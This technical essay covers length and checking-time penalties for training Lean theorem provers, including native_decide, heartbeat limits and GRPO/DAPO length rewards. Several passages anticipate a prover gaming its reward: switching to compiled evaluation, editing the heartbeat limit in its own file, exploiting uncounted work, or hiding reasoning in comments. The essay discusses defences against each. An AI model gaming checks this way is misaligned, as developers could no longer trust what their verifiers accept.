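Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. The cut-elimination theorem states that any proof in the standard systems of first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts, roughly by repeating a lemma's argument wherever the proof used the lemma.

Suppose $P(n)$ implies $P(n+1)$ for every natural number $n$. Applying this step twice proves a lemma that $P(n)$ implies $P(n+2)$, and applying that lemma twice proves that $P(n)$ implies $P(n+4)$. Twenty such lemmas, each with a two-step proof, show that $P(0)$ implies $P(1{,}048{,}576)$ in 40 steps. Without the lemmas, the proof has to apply the original step 1,048,576 times.

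The growth can be far worse when the lemmas have more complex statements. The known bounds are towers of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, whose height depends on how deeply logical operations are nested in the lemmas, and for some theorems the growth is nearly that large. In a passage of *Don't eliminate cut* quoted in *Explosion and Cut Required*, Boolos (1984) considered the freedom to prove and use lemmas the main advantage of natural deduction over the tree method, a proof system without cuts, and valued it above any closeness to ordinary reasoning.

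A length penalty can discourage or encourage a lemma, depending on how often the proof uses it. Suppose a lemma takes 12 tokens to state, 30 to prove and 2 to use. It lengthens a proof that needs the fact once, from 30 tokens to 44, but shortens one that needs it twice, from 60 to 46. If a one-token tactic can redo the argument each time, repeating the tactic takes fewer tokens than stating a lemma, however often the proof needs the fact. In `aime_1984_p1`, for example, `simp_all` made the formula for $u_n$ unnecessary in the script, but Lean had to do the repeated work.

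A proof can also leave out calculations that the checker can do itself. The logician Henk Barendregt named this principle after Henri Poincaré, who distinguished proving a theorem from merely verifying that two and two make four. Lean's kernel follows the principle to some extent, since it accepts that $3+4$ is 7 without a derivation. *Computational set theory* (Wiedijk, 2014) describes it as an extra proof rule that provides calculations without the need to prove them from the axioms.

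These calculations don't lengthen the proof, but the checker still has to do them, and it needs more code to do so. Wiedijk points out in the same message that the kernel of Coq, which computes in this way, is nearly as large as the whole of Mizar, another proof assistant. Andrej Bauer defends this tradeoff on his blog, Mathematics and Computation (2016). He wants checkers that remain trustworthy but let people express their mathematics more directly than a traditional formal derivation does.

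Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, report in unusual detail how much computation proof by evaluation takes. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, such as $72=2^3\times3^2$. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. Mian and Siddique proved in Lean that a certain search program can't miss a counterexample, then had the kernel run it on one interval after another. Each of their 3,524 certificates states that the program returns the expected result, and its proof is the single tactic `decide +kernel`. Checking all of them took the kernel about 46 hours of processor time.

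The scripts of these certificates give almost no indication of the time and memory needed to check them. Among the 320 that cover the numbers up to $10^{12}$, the first took 3.8 seconds and the last took between 242 and 305, although each handled about 2,500 powerful numbers. The last was slower because its numbers were larger. Mian and Siddique also tried to cover a whole range with one certificate, which took 12.6 seconds for the numbers up to $10^8$. Changing the exponent to 9 adds no tokens to the script, but the resulting check used more than 1.7 gigabytes of memory and never finished.

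Mian and Siddique made their proof much faster by adding text to it. Every certificate had been repeating the same tests on the possible values of one factor, so they wrote the values that passed into a table and had the kernel verify it once. The total time for the 320 certificates fell from 57,652 seconds to 2,422. The table for the larger bound of $10^{14}$ contains all the odd squarefree numbers up to 46,415, probably around 19,000 of them. A penalty on total project length would favor deleting the table.

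### Trusting the compiler

Lean's `native_decide` tactic avoids most of this kernel work by compiling the procedure to machine code, running it and accepting the result. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) compares compiled evaluation with evaluation in the kernel on the same source files, which prove bounds on the size of covering codes. A covering code is a set of words such that every possible word is within a given number of changes of a word in the set.

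| File | Kernel: time | Kernel: memory | Compiled: time | Compiled: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small codes, upper bounds | 99.5 min | 58.7 GiB | 24.0 s | 3.76 GiB |
| Small codes, lower bounds | 103.1 s | 7.46 GiB | 57.1 s | 3.63 GiB |
| Three published codes | 77.1 min | 357 GiB | 37.7 s | 3.75 GiB |

Compilation made the upper-bound file about 250 times as fast, but the lower-bound file less than twice as fast. The file of published codes was slow in the kernel even though its proofs already contained certificates. For each possible word, the source records which position, if any, to change to reach a word in the code. Lean therefore doesn't have to search, but the kernel still has to check thousands of these records.

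A proof that uses compiled evaluation is only as reliable as the compiler and the library code that the compiled program calls. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, uses `native_decide` directly in 145 of its 2,627 theorems, because the kernel either can't evaluate the matrix calculations or runs out of time. It warns that one compiler bug could invalidate all 145, but adds that nobody has reported such a bug in practice. However, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that known faults in compiled evaluation have produced proofs of "False", from which anything follows. Those faults may not affect the card game's calculations.

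Lean's axiom report shows this dependence by listing everything a theorem assumes without proof. An ordinary Mathlib proof relies on at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Until early 2026, a proof by compiled evaluation added general axioms stating that the compiler is correct. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each compiled calculation would instead add its own axiom, stating that the calculation returned true. The axiom report for *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) lists 1,215 such axioms.

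A project can limit what it takes on trust by proving its program correct and relying on the compiler only to run it. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) does this with 25 checking programs. The kernel verifies that if a program returns true, the mathematical statement holds, so readers have to trust only that Lean ran the program correctly. The tactic `bv_decide` similarly uses a compiled program to check a certificate from an external solver, so nobody has to trust the solver.

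The tool `lean4checker` adds further protection by running the stored proofs through the kernel again, which exposes theorems that someone added without a proper check. It can't confirm a compiled calculation, because it has no access to the compiler. Re-checking and axiom reports therefore catch different problems. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a project about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, re-checks its library and also traces the axioms behind all 102,116 of its definitions and theorems. It uses its own script for the tracing because Lean's built-in report can miss axioms in one unusual situation.

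Benchmarks such as miniF2F supply only the statements, so whether a prover may use compiled evaluation depends on the program that checks its answers. The Lean community's `comparator`, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, disallows `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that all evaluations forbid or restrict `native_decide`, and Mian and Siddique ban it from their project and enforce this automatically. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends `comparator` for high-risk cases.

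The same restriction matters in training, especially if the reward includes checking time. On the published codes, a prover could cut its checking time from 77 minutes to 38 seconds by changing one tactic, and no improvement to the argument is likely to save as much. Developers can remove this incentive by accepting only proofs that use no axioms beyond the three standard ones. A list of permitted axioms is safer than a list of banned ones, because a filter for only the old compiler axioms would have missed the new ones after Breitner's change.

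### Would a penalty on term size be better?

A penalty on the size of the proof term would probably have favored the original proof in both slow cases. The term for the original `mathd_numbertheory_711` proof needs 69 short refutations and at most 142 further cases, while the term for the shortened proof needs up to 5,041 cases. The penalty also would not depend on comments, layout or the number of tactics on a line.

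But it would strongly favor proof by evaluation. A prover could turn the last part of `mathd_numbertheory_711` into one statement about all pairs of numbers up to 71 and prove it with `decide`. The table compares the options.

| How to check the pairs | Script | Proof term | Kernel's computation | Trusts the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into 5,041 cases | Short | Very large | Large | No |
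| Use `omega` to exclude 69 values of $m$ first | Five tokens longer | Much smaller | Much smaller | No |
| Evaluate in the kernel | Short | Tiny | All 5,041 pairs | No |
| Evaluate with compiled code | Short | Tiny | Almost none | Yes |

For a check this small, evaluation in the kernel may well be the best choice. But a penalty on term size doesn't increase as the calculation grows. Mian and Siddique's 3.8-second and 305-second certificates have terms of almost the same size, so a prover would have no reason to prefer the faster one, or to replace a huge calculation with an argument that makes most of it unnecessary. If the developers also allowed compiled evaluation, its penalty would be about the same as for evaluation in the kernel.

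Term size also depends on how developers count. Lean can store a repeated expression once and refer to it many times. An expression might contain two copies of a smaller one, which contains two copies of a still smaller one, and so on for 20 levels. It would have 21 distinct parts but more than two million when written out in full. Counting distinct parts is closer to the memory Lean uses. Developers would also have to count the terms of any new lemmas, or a prover could make its proof look smaller by moving nearly all of it into a lemma and referring to that lemma by name.

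Citing an existing library theorem would add little to the size of a proof term, however long that theorem's own proof is. A penalty on term size would therefore encourage a prover to look for results already in Mathlib, which is usually good practice. It would be less fair to proofs about abstract structures, because terms spell out details that the script leaves implicit, such as which kind of addition a plus sign means. These details can take up much of a term without making the argument any harder.

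Gu and colleagues' shortening method works with any measure that a program can compute from a proof, which would include term size. They tested it only with token count and heartbeats, so the effect of using term size on the proofs a model writes is still unknown. Term size would also not reflect the time Lean spends on searches that produce small certificates, such as the extra four seconds that `nlinarith` needed with 18 hints.

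## Penalties on checking time and proofs near the limit

Developers can measure checking time in seconds or in heartbeats, the unit Lean uses to limit computation. Even a prover with a binary reward usually trains under a crude penalty on checking time, because the checker stops any proof that takes too long to check, and that proof counts as a failure.

### What a heartbeat counts

According to Lean's documentation, the heartbeat count is the number of small memory allocations in one thread. Tactics allocate memory as they build new expressions, so the count rises roughly with the work they do. Lean counts single allocations internally, but users set the limit, `maxHeartbeats`, in thousands. Mathlib's documentation puts the usual limit at 200,000, or 200 million allocations. A direct proof that 42 equals 6 × 7 takes about 51 heartbeats.

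The limit applies to each theorem separately. In *Heartbeats*, on the Lean community's chat server, Dorais (2021) asked whether breaking a long proof into lemmas would help it stay under the limit. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, replied that it would, because Lean resets the counter before each command, such as a theorem or a definition. For example, a theorem with three parts that take 90,000 heartbeats each would fail under the default limit, but it would pass if split into three lemmas and a short final theorem. A heartbeat limit therefore encourages lemmas in proofs that take many heartbeats, where a penalty per tactic often discourages them. It doesn't cap the total heartbeats for a file, since a model can write any number of lemmas.

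The heartbeat count includes little or none of some kinds of work. A long calculation that allocates no memory adds nothing, although programmers can raise the counter by hand to give such code more weight, according to Lean's documentation. Work in another thread or in an external program isn't counted either. A penalty on heartbeats would therefore favor tactics that pass their work to an outside solver or to compiled code, even when they take longer. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem with threads by turning off asynchronous elaboration, which lets Lean work on a proof in a separate thread, whenever they counted heartbeats.

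Heartbeats are also a poor guide to memory use. Another user in the same discussion asked whether to allow 10 kilobytes per heartbeat, so that a machine with 16 gigabytes could run a million heartbeats. De Moura answered that it depends on the program. A program that keeps allocating and freeing memory has a high count but uses little memory, and a few huge arrays can take up a lot of memory with a low count. Checking thousands of untested proofs at once therefore requires a separate memory limit.

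### Limits and unstable verdicts

Suppose a checker allows 60 seconds per proof, and a proof takes 50 seconds on an idle machine. If the machine is busy with other proofs and checking takes 1.5 times as long, the same proof needs 75 seconds and fails. Its heartbeat count would hardly change, because checking it makes the same memory allocations however long they take.

| Limit | On a different computer | On a busy computer | After a new version of Lean or Mathlib |
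|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Nearly the same count | Nearly the same count | Count can change |
| Seconds | Time changes | Time changes | Time can change |

Even heartbeat counts vary slightly. In an example from Mathlib's documentation, ten runs of a trivial definition take between 7 and 8 heartbeats. *mathlib test build fails (8 instead of 7 heartbeats)* (Reichert, 2025) describes a Mathlib test that failed because a seemingly unrelated change to Lean raised a count by one. A difference of one doesn't matter to a proof well inside a limit of 200,000, but these examples are too small to show how much the counts of large proofs vary.

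Users have also reported timeouts on one computer that didn't occur on another. Macbeth (2023), in *timeouts*, reports a "deterministic" timeout in an editor while the same code seemed to compile elsewhere. Springer (2021), in *Can't reproduce timeout locally*, describes a proof that timed out on the project's build server but not on a local machine, and wondered whether the server was overloaded. These are anecdotes, and an editor setting or a difference in software could explain them just as well as an unstable count could.

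Lean sometimes enforces a different limit from the one the user set. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, set the limit to a billion heartbeats in the file and a million on the command line, and still got an error at 200,000. Lean also has a separate heartbeat limit for the part of elaboration that searches for facts such as "the integers form a ring", so a proof can time out with most of its main budget left. Before training, developers should run a few proofs with known heartbeat counts on either side of the limit to see where the checker stops.

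Published provers don't all keep Lean's default heartbeat limit. Ji and colleagues' prompt starts with a Lean file containing the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which turns the limit off. Only a limit on seconds or memory can then stop a runaway tactic. Gu and colleagues' original PutnamBench proofs average 221,000 heartbeats, so some must have needed more than the default, unless the heartbeats were spread over several theorems. A model that writes the whole file could also change the limit by editing one line. Developers who want to enforce the limit should therefore set it in the checker and reject files that alter it.

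The checking service, rather than the proof, can also cause a timeout. Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, runs Lean on far more machines than it uses for its models. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale* lists among the service's requirements that a client can reconnect and resume its work after a timeout or network problem. Without something similar, a prover in training would sometimes get a failing reward for a correct proof because the connection dropped.

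Isabelle relies more on limits in seconds. Its `smt` tactic, for instance, sets a fixed time limit on each step when it replays an external solver's proof, and users have fixed proofs that exceeded this limit by switching it off. Time limits inside a tactic can also change the proof without making it fail. If a tactic tries one method for two seconds and then falls back on another, a slower machine may produce a different proof.

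Under GRPO, an unlucky timeout does the most damage on easy theorems. If 32 attempts at a theorem all produce correct proofs but one times out because the machine was busy, rewards of 1 and 0 give the 31 accepted proofs an advantage of about +0.18 each and the timed-out proof −5.57, even though its text may be identical to that of an accepted proof. DAPO's filter wouldn't remove the group, since it contains both a success and a failure. Checking a proof again after a timeout is a remedy that takes little extra compute, because it adds work only for the attempts that timed out.

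### A penalty with a single step

A limit acts as a penalty that is zero up to a certain cost and then takes away the whole reward. If $H$ is a proof's heartbeat count and $L$ the limit, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the proof is valid and } H\le L,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With the limit $L$ at 200,000 heartbeats, a proof that takes 5,000 gets the same reward as one that takes 195,000, so the model gains nothing by staying well inside the limit. Ordinary error handling, such as wrapping a slow call in `try`, generally won't save a proof that exceeds the limit, because Lean does not treat a heartbeat timeout like a normal tactic failure.

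A proof close to the limit is fragile, however. If a change makes every proof take 10% more heartbeats, those that took more than $200{,}000/1.1\approx181{,}800$ will fail, although their arguments are still valid. New releases can cause such slowdowns. Lavino (2024), in *(deterministic) timeout*, describes code that used to run and then hit the 200,000 limit, though its author had not edited it. Another user suspected that a definition the code depended on had changed.

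The number of proofs that would break depends on how many fall between 181,800 and 200,000. The limit alone doesn't increase the number in that range. If a prover's proofs vary in how much computation they take to check, for reasons unrelated to success, the limit removes those above 200,000 and doesn't change the rest. A chart of accepted proofs would then end abruptly at the limit, with no cluster just below it.

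Proofs cluster near the limit when extra work raises the chance of success. Suppose a model is choosing how many hints to give `nlinarith` under a limit of 200,000 heartbeats. Each hint adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success, and each product of two hints adds 1,000 heartbeats to a fixed 5,000. Since $k$ hints produce $k(k+1)/2$ products, 18 hints take 176,000 heartbeats, 19 take 195,000 and 20 take 215,000. With no penalty on checking time, the best choice is 19 hints, which gives a success rate of 76%. The proof then finishes 2.5% below the limit, because every hint that fits improves the success rate.

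Splitting into cases can have the same effect. More cases make each goal easier for the automation, so a model may keep splitting until the budget runs out. People run into this too. In *A question about Lean*, Kocsis (2024) reached the default limit in a proof with deeply nested cases. Kocsis had got around the problem in a similar proof by first proving well-chosen lemmas and rewriting with them.

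### Moving proofs away from the edge

The natural remedy seems to be a smooth penalty. A valid proof could earn $1-\varepsilon H/L$, so that every heartbeat lowers the reward slightly. Dividing by the limit $L$ keeps $H/L$ between 0 and 1. For the `nlinarith` example, the table compares this reward with one that gives 1 up to 180,000 heartbeats and 0.9 from there to the limit. Each entry is an average reward that includes the chance that the call fails.

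| Hints | Heartbeats | Limit only | Smooth, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Smooth, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.9 above 180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26,000 | 0.240 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.240 |
| 16 | 141,000 | 0.640 | 0.595 | 0.414 | 0.640 |
| 18 | 176,000 | 0.720 | 0.657 | 0.403 | 0.720 |
| 19 | 195,000 | 0.760 | 0.686 | 0.390 | 0.684 |
| 20 | 215,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mild smooth penalty does not change the best number of hints, because the nineteenth hint still adds more to the reward through success than it loses to the penalty. Using 18 hints becomes better than using 19 only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.37. At 0.5, the best choice falls to 16 hints and the success rate to 64%. A penalty small enough not to reduce the success rate therefore also leaves the proofs near the limit.

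Reducing the reward only near the limit works better here. If proofs above 180,000 heartbeats receive a reward of 0.9, the best choice is 18 hints, and the success rate falls by just 4 percentage points. A 10% slowdown would take that proof to 193,600 heartbeats, which is still within the limit. The reduction must be large enough to outweigh the higher success rate from using more hints. With a reward of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the model would go back to 19 hints.

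Developers can also check proofs in training under a stricter limit than their users will have. If the users' limit is 200,000 heartbeats, a proof that passes at about 166,700 will still pass after a 20% slowdown, and one that passes at 100,000 will still pass if its checking time doubles. Proofs may still gather below the stricter limit, but they would then have room to spare in normal use. However, the model gets no reward for theorems it can prove only by exceeding the stricter limit. Outside training, developers can keep such proofs. They can recheck each finished proof at the stricter limit and mark those that fail as likely to break.

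Mathlib maintainers have debated how far a proof's limit should exceed what the proof currently needs, though they usually raise the limit for a slow proof instead of making the proof faster. Morrison (2023), in *let's not crank maxHeartbeats as low as possible*, objected to limits set just above that need, because a small change earlier in the library can push the proof past its limit and leave someone else with a puzzling error far from their own work. Morrison recommended the smallest sufficient limit among 200,000, 400,000, 800,000 and so on, and Mathlib's counting command suggests limits of this form. Jireh Loreaux thought a factor of two was too much and preferred a margin of 10 to 20%, so that the error would still alert people to a real slowdown.

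The doubling rule protects proofs very unevenly. A proof that takes 190,000 heartbeats keeps the default limit and can slow down by only 5%, while one that takes 210,000 gets a limit of 400,000 and can slow down by 90%. A fixed percentage would protect both equally. In the same discussion, Marcus Rossel asked why people shouldn't just set an enormous limit. Mario Carneiro answered that they would then miss the chance to review a proof that later becomes much slower to check. An enormous limit would also let a single bad attempt by a prover in training occupy a machine for a long time.

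A fairly simple measurement could show how often trained provers write proofs close to their limits. Researchers would record the heartbeats of every accepted proof before and after training, and rerun timed-out attempts with no limit. They would then look for a cluster of proofs just below the limit that was absent before training. An abrupt end at the limit would not be evidence of clustering, since any limit produces one. The most convincing test would compare two training runs, with limits of 200,000 and 400,000 heartbeats, to see whether the cluster moves with the limit. Checking each proof twenty times, on idle and busy machines, would also show how many verdicts change and how close to the limit a proof has to be for that to happen.

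Gu and colleagues' averages give a rough upper bound on the share of proofs near the limit in one collection. Their original miniF2F proofs average 36,300 heartbeats, or 18% of the default limit. Given that average, and since no count is negative, at most a fifth of the proofs can use more than 181,800 heartbeats, and the true share is probably much smaller. But Gu and colleagues took the shortest proof of each problem, which may have left out some of the proofs that use the most heartbeats. The problems are also mostly competition exercises, which rarely require that much work from the prover.

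### Choosing fast proofs instead of short ones

The best evidence on what minimizing heartbeats favors comes from a second experiment by Gu and colleagues. They repeated their eight rounds of shortening with the same model, but in each round kept the valid rewrite with the fewest heartbeats instead of the fewest tokens. The table compares the two methods. A proof counts as more than 10% faster if its original running time is more than 1.1 times the new one.

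| | Original | Selected for length | Selected for heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, average tokens | 334 | 75 | 96 |
| miniF2F, more than 10% faster | – | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
| miniF2F, more than 50% faster | – | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |
| PutnamBench, average tokens | 1,468 | 811 | 904 |

Selecting for length made some miniF2F proofs much slower, but selecting for heartbeats did not. The method replaces a proof only with one that needs fewer heartbeats, so no proof could end up needing more. Gu and colleagues also plotted the results in seconds, and no proof became slower by that measure either. Heartbeats were therefore a good proxy for running time on this collection.

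The average miniF2F proof fell from 36,300 heartbeats to 10,400, and the average PutnamBench proof from 221,000 to 111,000. Gu and colleagues counted with Mathlib's `#count_heartbeats`, which uses the same unit as `maxHeartbeats`, so these figures are directly comparable to the default limit of 200,000. The PutnamBench average started above that limit and ended at a little over half of it, but an average doesn't show how many individual proofs dropped below the limit.

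The proofs that were slowest to check improved most. On miniF2F, total heartbeats fell by 71%, while the average reduction per proof was 57%. On PutnamBench, the figures were 50% and 39.5%. Long proofs, by contrast, had shrunk proportionally less than short ones. A slow proof may contain a single slow call that a better tactic can replace.

The linter's results are further evidence that shortening a proof doesn't always make it much less work to check. The linter cut the length of the miniF2F proofs by nearly a tenth, but their heartbeats fell only from 36,300 to 36,200. ProofOptimizer shortened Seed-Prover's proof of olympiad Problem 3 by more than half, but its running time fell only from 39.7 seconds to 39.1. For Problem 5, a similar reduction in length nearly halved the running time, from 61.0 seconds to 33.7.

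In the heartbeat experiment, Gu and colleagues changed only how they chose among rewrites. They did not retrain the model, which had already learned to write short proofs. The result therefore shows that a model trained for brevity also writes many fast proofs, and that choosing the fast ones adds about 21 tokens per proof on miniF2F. The experiment did not test what a model would write if its reward depended on heartbeats. Such a model might learn to search less and state more steps explicitly, or to exploit work that the heartbeat count misses.

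A prover penalized for checking time would probably stop leaving library searches in its finished proofs. The Lean tactic `exact?` searches the library for a result that closes the goal. It takes a single token in the script, but Lean repeats the search each time it checks the file. Writing down the lemma it finds usually takes more tokens and far less time. A length penalty therefore favors the search, even though the written lemma is also more useful to a reader. Before shortening Seed-Prover's proofs, Gu and colleagues replaced the `exact?` calls in them with the lemmas found.

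Combining a penalty on seconds with GRPO's usual normalization would create a problem that token counts don't have. Suppose a model writes the same correct proof four times, and small variations in load make the checks take 0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03 seconds. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages from +1.34 for the fastest check to −1.34 for the slowest, however small the penalty is. These errors would average out over many groups, but until then they would add noise to exactly the groups where every attempt succeeds.

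Heartbeats vary less, but the division would magnify a difference between 7 and 8 just as much. Rounding the counts helps, although two nearly equal counts can still round to different values. Leaving out the division avoids the problem.

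## Penalties on reasoning text and verifier calls

A reward can penalize the reasoning text that a prover writes in ordinary language, which is often many times longer than the proof. Some provers also send drafts to Lean partway through a response, and a reward can penalize those calls as well. Most experiments with either penalty use models that answer questions or solve informal problems without a proof assistant, so their results apply to formal provers only by analogy.

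### Two lengths in one response

Suppose a response contains 9,666 tokens of reasoning and then a proof of 334 tokens, the average length of Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs. If the reward for a valid proof falls by 0.01 for every 1,000 tokens in the response, the penalty is 0.10. Shortening the proof from 334 tokens to 75, the average reduction ProofOptimizer achieves, would reduce the penalty by about 0.0026. Cutting a tenth of the reasoning would reduce it by 0.0097, nearly four times as much. A penalty on the whole response is therefore mostly a penalty on reasoning, and developers who want shorter proofs have to measure the proof separately.

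In some provers the boundary between reasoning and proof is hard to draw. A response from Ji and colleagues' prover can contain reasoning, a failed draft, Lean's error messages, more reasoning and a corrected proof. Counting every token would penalize the model for both proofs and for text that Lean generated. Ji and colleagues leave Lean's messages out of the training loss because the model didn't produce them, and a length penalty should leave them out for the same reason. Otherwise a draft with a long error message would receive a larger penalty than one with a short message.

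If developers penalize only the text before the proof, the model could move its reasoning into Lean comments, so developers have to count those comments as reasoning too.

### Ranking responses within a group

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe a length reward for a general reasoning model. It places each response between the shortest and the longest in its group. If response $i$ has length $L_i$, counting both the reasoning and the answer, then

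$$\lambda_i = 0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}.$$

A correct response earns $\lambda_i$, and a wrong one earns the smaller of $\lambda_i$ and 0. The developers multiply this value by a weight and add it to the reward for correctness. The table applies the formula to five attempts at one theorem.

| Length (tokens) | Outcome | $\lambda_i$ | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Valid proof | 0.50 | 0.50 |
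| 7,000 | Failure | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Valid proof | 0 | 0 |
| 13,000 | Failure | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 16,000 | Valid proof | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If success earns 1 and failure 0, every valid proof scores higher than every failure as long as the length reward's weight is below 2. But the length reward depends only on where a response's length falls between the shortest and longest in its group. Two valid responses of 10,000 and 10,012 tokens would earn 0.5 and −0.5, the same as responses of 4,000 and 16,000. One very long failure can also change the scores of other responses. If a sixth attempt ran to 40,000 tokens, the 16,000-token proof would go from −0.50 to about +0.17.

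*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this reward also pushes wrong answers to be shorter, which could teach a model to gain reward by being brief. It says designs that reward brevity only in correct answers achieve higher accuracy. The objection applies only to failures in the longer half of the length range, since the others earn 0. For provers, it matters most on theorems that no attempt proves. Four failures of 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens would earn 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.50, so the model would learn to give up sooner on theorems that may need the longest reasoning.

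Kimi Team found in early experiments that the length penalty could slow early training, so they trained without it at first and then applied it at a constant strength. A prover could follow the same schedule, which would at least let it learn to prove theorems before learning to write less.

### A penalty that starts near the limit

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the variant of GRPO that Ji and colleagues use, leaves most responses alone and charges only the longest. The penalty is 0 up to a threshold, then falls in a straight line to −1 at the maximum length:

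$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}},\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<L\le L_{\max},\\[6pt] -1 & L>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

In the experiments the maximum length was 20,480 tokens, and the penalty rose linearly from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096, starting at 16,384. A response of 18,432 tokens therefore loses 0.5. Before the penalty, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so at that length a correct response would earn 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. A correct response that ends at the limit would earn 0, still more than any wrong one.

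The penalty's shape resembles that of the reduced reward near a heartbeat limit, which moved proofs away from the limit with little loss in success rate. Here too, a response of 2,000 tokens gets no more reward than one of 15,000, so the penalty gives the model no incentive to drop a plan or a check from a response of ordinary length. The penalty applies to failures only when they are very long.

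*DAPO* added its changes one at a time and tested each step on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, averaging the scores over 32 runs. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss raised the score to 36%, a change to the clipping rule raised it to 38%, and the soft penalty raised it to 41%. The order may affect how much each change seems to add, but the first gain suggests that treating every truncated response as a failure had been a misleading training signal, since some contained sound reasoning that hit the length limit. The same problem arises in training a prover when the limit cuts off a response just before the proof.

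### How averaging the loss favors some lengths

A training method can favor certain lengths without any length term in the reward. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. In a group of $G$ responses, each token of response $i$, which has $L_i$ tokens, has weight $1/(G\,L_i)$. *DAPO* instead averages the loss over all tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight.

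| Response | Weight per token, averaged per response | Weight per token, averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1/4,000 | 1/18,000 |
| 16,000 tokens | 1/32,000 | 1/18,000 |

If both responses contain valid proofs and have the same positive advantage, averaging per response reinforces each token of the short one eight times as strongly, which favors short successes. If both responses fail and have the same negative advantage, it penalizes each token of the short one eight times as strongly, which favors long failures. The effect on average length therefore depends on how often the model succeeds.

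On hard problems the second effect can dominate. The longest responses in *DAPO*'s training often contained gibberish and repeated words. Averaging per response discouraged them too weakly, so response length and randomness both grew too much. Averaging over all tokens raised the AIME score by only one point, from 41% to 42%, but made training more stable.

The effect on a Lean prover was larger. Training collapsed when Ji and colleagues averaged the loss per response, but it was stable, and responses grew slightly longer, when they averaged over all tokens. Their explanation is that responses with Lean feedback are long and vary widely in length, so averaging per response weakens what the model learns from the longest ones. They compared only one pair of runs, both with the same 7-billion-parameter model. They label the collapsed run GRPO and the stable one DAPO, so the runs may have differed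 in more than the averaging.

The way the loss is averaged also changes the effect of an explicit length penalty. Suppose the penalty gives the 2,000-token proof an advantage of +1 and the 16,000-token proof an advantage of −1. With averaging per response, each token in the short proof has eight times the weight of a token in the long one. With averaging over all tokens, each token has the same weight, so the long proof has eight times as much influence in total. Two experiments with identical penalties could therefore produce quite different provers if they averaged the loss differently.

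### What provers do about reasoning length

Developers of formal provers have mostly encouraged long reasoning. Ji and colleagues describe Kimina-Prover as alternating informal reasoning with pieces of Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as breaking a hard theorem into subgoals. Goedel-Prover-V2 also writes long reasoning before its answers. Ji and colleagues started from small versions of Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and allowed about 16,000 tokens per response, twice the limit in their earlier Leanabell-Prover.

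The rewards for the two Leanabell provers and Seed-Prover 1.5 do not penalize reasoning text. The limit on response length works like the limit on checking time, since an attempt that reaches it fails without a finished proof.

Without a penalty, length can increase or decrease during training. Seed-Prover 1.5's attempts became much shorter, while the responses of Ji and colleagues' prover grew slightly. The choice of theorems may explain part of the difference, since Seed-Prover 1.5 came to prove most of its training problems. Ji and colleagues trained only on theorems that their model had proved in one to four of eight attempts, which left 3,800 theorems for one base model and 1,700 for the other. A control run without a penalty should therefore use the same theorems as the run with one.

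Developers can also reduce the computation used for reasoning without changing the reward. When Lean rejects a draft, Ji and colleagues give the model all of its earlier reasoning along with the error messages. They suggest keeping only the useful parts of that reasoning in future versions, which would shorten the text the model processes at each revision. The model could still reason at length about a new theorem.

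### Does shorter reasoning lose useful steps?

Results from informal problems are mixed and depend heavily on where the penalty applies. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance, even when wrong answers earn 0 regardless of length. It attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem. A flat penalty per token lowers the reward most on hard problems, which need the most reasoning. In an initial experiment, *Think Right* (2025) found that favoring shorter attempts drastically reduced both length and accuracy. To fix this, it set a minimum bonus for correct responses longer than the group's median, so that slightly longer reasoning no longer caused a sharp drop in reward.

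*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) had more success by rewarding brevity only on easy problems. Responses became much shorter and accuracy hardly changed. However, the paper reports the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that lost no more than one point on a validation set. This choice partly explains the small loss, though the result still shows that such a checkpoint existed.

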